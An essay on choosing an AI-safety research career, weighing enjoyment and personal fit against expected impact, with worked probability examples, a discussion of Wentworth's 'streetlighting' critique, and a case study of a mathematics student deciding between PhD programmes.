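The mathematician Richard Hamming had a blunter way of raising the subject. As Farnam Street tells it, he joined the chemists' lunch table and asked what the important problems in chemistry were. Later he asked which important problems they were working on, and eventually why they were working on something that was neither important nor likely to become so. After that he had to eat with the engineers. In the autumn, one chemist told him he had thought about the question all summer and was glad he had, though he hadn't changed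 his research. A few months later, the chemist was head of his group.

Any of the chemists could have replied, truthfully or not, that they had a comparative advantage in their current problem. This can be a good answer, since a hundred chemists shouldn't all attack one problem. The cut-off rule is a stricter test because a researcher must also estimate what she would produce in the other kind of work. She should also estimate what she could produce after some training. A student who has spent four years on mathematics and four weeks on machine learning will seem naturally suited to mathematics if she counts only her present skills.

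### Why enjoying the work still counts

She can still consider what she likes. People tend to work harder and longer at things they enjoy, as several readers told Joris P. One of them imagined someone who cares about climate change but moves into AI safety out of duty. Even if she could excel there, that person would compete for jobs with people who have more experience and find it easier to motivate themselves.

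*Two views on impact* contrasts choosing a career by personal fit with choosing it by how much good one more person could do in each cause. On the second view, people should distrust a match between what they like most and what does most good, and should sometimes put up with work they like less. Even on this view, though, people are probably better at things they like.

Enjoying the work could have a large effect, particularly on long projects. Suppose that it raises a researcher's yearly output by 30% and lowers her chance of quitting each year from 10% to 5%. Over two years she would produce about a third more than if she didn't enjoy the work, and over ten years 60% more. If the project pays off only for someone who is still there after ten years, enjoyment makes it 2.2 times as valuable, because her chance of lasting that long rises from 35% to 60% and her yearly output is 30% higher.

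So temperament should weigh more heavily in a choice about ten years of theory than in one about a four-month fellowship. Unfortunately, her judgement is also hardest to check in the longer choice, because a student who loves the subject will keep going through difficult years whether the programme is good or bad.

She should also count enjoyment only once. If it has already raised her estimate of what she would produce, she can't use it again to break a tie in favour of theory. Her advantage of 2.2 is also limited, so if a year of ordinary work on something else would do five times as much good, she should do that or admit that impact isn't her only aim.

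A reader of *Helping newcomers be more objective with career choice* pointed out that, besides doing good, most people want a career that they enjoy, that pays well and that their families respect. Yet people in effective altruism often assume that a person's job must be their answer to how they can do the most good. A comment on *You don't need to justify everything* adds that people who always have to justify themselves by impact get better at producing unselfish excuses. Someone willing to consider that they chose their career to impress friends or please their parents may understand themselves better.

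A student could say, for example, that she expects theory to do 20% less good than the alternative but is choosing it because she would be happier. That is a reasonable way to choose a career, and it keeps her preference from changing her estimate, so she would notice if the 20% became 80%.

### The pull of near-term work

The pay on a company fellowship can bias an estimate as easily as a love of theorems can. Near-term work also offers admiring colleagues and results within weeks, and very early timelines make a job at a frontier company look like the most important job in the world. Suppose an engineer with such an offer would conclude "near-term work is best for me" 95% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false. If she started out 50% confident that it was true, reaching that conclusion should raise her confidence to only 54%.

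One reader of *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* agreed with the post but said that mechanistic interpretability researchers rarely get the same warning, even when they chose the field because they already liked it.

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most of the field works on problems because they are easy, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagines two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with its sensors. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves for technical governance. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other and gets some small, tangible results. He and his funders think he is making progress, so he stays. Because people like Alice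 leave and people like Bob stay, the field can fill up with researchers working on easy problems even if everyone is honest.

Wentworth also thinks newcomers flinch from hard problems and find a reason for it afterwards. One reason he lists is that work on near-term AI will lead to systems that can solve the harder problems. This is close to the argument for leaving the theory of agents to AI. That argument deserves a serious answer whoever makes it, but an engineer who finds it persuasive should check whether she was already looking for a reason to avoid the theory.

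Alice's story also shows that work on hard theory can give some evidence early. She couldn't tell whether the problem was soluble, but within months she knew that she had no way to approach it.

Wentworth admits that he is speculating, unfairly, about what other people are thinking. One later reviewer thought that most of the essay was a complaint that other researchers' taste differs from his, and that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. Wentworth's remedy, to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, fits the approach he already favoured. Another reviewer liked the essay more but thought that researchers with well-developed taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly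 at the central problem. If so, asking all researchers to justify their topics by importance could put some of the best people off good work.

### Four checks and how they fail

A researcher can write down her forecast before she thinks about plans, which is the order in Kidd's procedure. A written record also makes it easier to follow his warning against skewing the probabilities. This check fails if she already knows which forecast suits her, as she would after reading the table at the start of this section. It helps to choose a rule for the forecast first, such as averaging three published ones, and to keep the dated record.

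She can change the forecast when she learns something, but the changes shouldn't all favour her plan. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt her plan, five in a row would all help it only about 3% of the time. Kidd similarly argues that someone who can predict how her plans will change should have changed them already. One reader of his post thought people's timelines had kept getting shorter because they hadn't changed their minds enough each time.

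She can also ask what she would advise a stranger with the same record. This removes some of the temptation, because she doesn't mind if a stranger has to learn engineering. But she writes the description, and "a gifted mathematician with deep intuitions" will get different advice from "a student with good marks who hasn't done any research". She should include only what someone else could verify, such as her grades and the projects she finished or dropped. She should describe her temperament too, but through her behaviour. "Worked on one problem for eight months without being told to" is much stronger evidence for an adviser than "loves theory".

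Choosing a date or result that would make her switch is harder than it looks. The software engineer who allowed himself a fixed fraction of his time for exploring found that the deadline moved by years depending on when he started counting. A result can be just as flexible, because almost anyone can report "promising progress" after a year. But a strict rule may be far too strict. With the figures given earlier for a ten-year programme, quitting after two years without results would end 90% of the promising programmes.

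She needs an intermediate result that separates promising programmes from hopeless ones. Suppose a promising programme has a 70% chance of producing a definition that another researcher uses within a year, and a hopeless one has a 20% chance. If she starts at even odds, success would raise her confidence in the programme to 78% and failure would lower it to 27%. She risks becoming like Bob and picking a milestone because she can reach it.

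Finally, someone else can estimate her impact. How much this helps depends on who that person is and what they know. The table starts from the 36% she reached on her own and assumes the adviser hasn't heard her opinion. The rates are again invented.

| Adviser | Recommends theory if it is best | Recommends theory if it isn't | Her chance after "do theory" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorist who loves theory as she does | 90% | 70% | 41% |
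| Someone with no preference but little information | 70% | 40% | 49% |
| An engineer who usually recommends engineering | 30% | 10% | 62% |

The engineer's recommendation is worth the most because she rarely gives it. The theorist rarely advises against theory, so that advice would lower the student's chance to about 16%. The check fails if the student chooses whom to ask by guessing what they will say, or tells them what she hopes to hear. Advice may also be biased because supervisors want students or friends want to be kind. Even an honest outsider may know too little about the work to judge it.

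### A student who loves topology

Suppose a 21-year-old in the last year of a mathematics degree loves topology and is applying for two PhDs that start in autumn 2027. One is in pure mathematics, and she says she would use it to develop a theory of agents. The other is with a machine learning group whose supervisor works on AI safety.

She decides to average the three forecasts in the first table before scoring anything, which gives 30% by the end of 2031, 20% for 2032–2038 and 50% later. With the same scores as before, the applied doctorate gets 5.7 and the theoretical programme 4.7. The theoretical programme would come out ahead only if she raised its score for the last period from 9 to above 11, so she can now ask what she has done that would justify the increase.

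If she wrote out her record as though it were a stranger's, it would include excellent marks, a dissertation finished early, and two programming projects abandoned after a few weeks. She would tell the stranger to go into mathematics, but she wouldn't tell him he was likely to advance alignment theory, because nothing in the record suggests he has tried. The two abandoned projects are evidence against the machine learning PhD, and she should lower its scores if she thinks she would abandon that too. The PhD leads 5.7 to 4.7, so a fall of about 18% would make the two equal.

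Next she gives the one-page record to an engineer and to a theorist who has no interest in supervising her, without saying which place she wants. Her topology professor's opinion of her mathematical ability is useful, but he probably has no view on whether a theory of agents needs mathematics.

She is most likely to skip this last question. Even if the field needs more theorists, the most useful mathematics probably isn't the kind she likes most. A theory of agents might need probability, logic and game theory much more than topology. If she is willing to spend her first year learning those, her plan is at least aimed at the problem. But if every version of the plan needs topology, she has to explain a second coincidence between what the field needs and what she likes.

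Universities usually want an answer in the spring, so she has time for a small test. From January to March 2027 she spends ten hours a week trying to define what it means for a very simple agent to accept correction, then looking for cases where her definition fails. She writes down in advance that she will take the machine learning place unless she has found a definition, a case where it fails, and a repair that the theorist thinks is worth pursuing. About 120 hours can't show whether she would succeed over ten years, and a slow starter might fail the test unfairly. But the test gives her more evidence than she has now, and it helps her find out whether she likes this work or only a related subject.

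If by the end of March she has read three chapters of topology and written half a page about agents, that shows she wanted to do mathematics more than alignment research. She can still accept the pure mathematics place, since loving a subject is a good reason to study it, but she shouldn't count those five years as alignment research.
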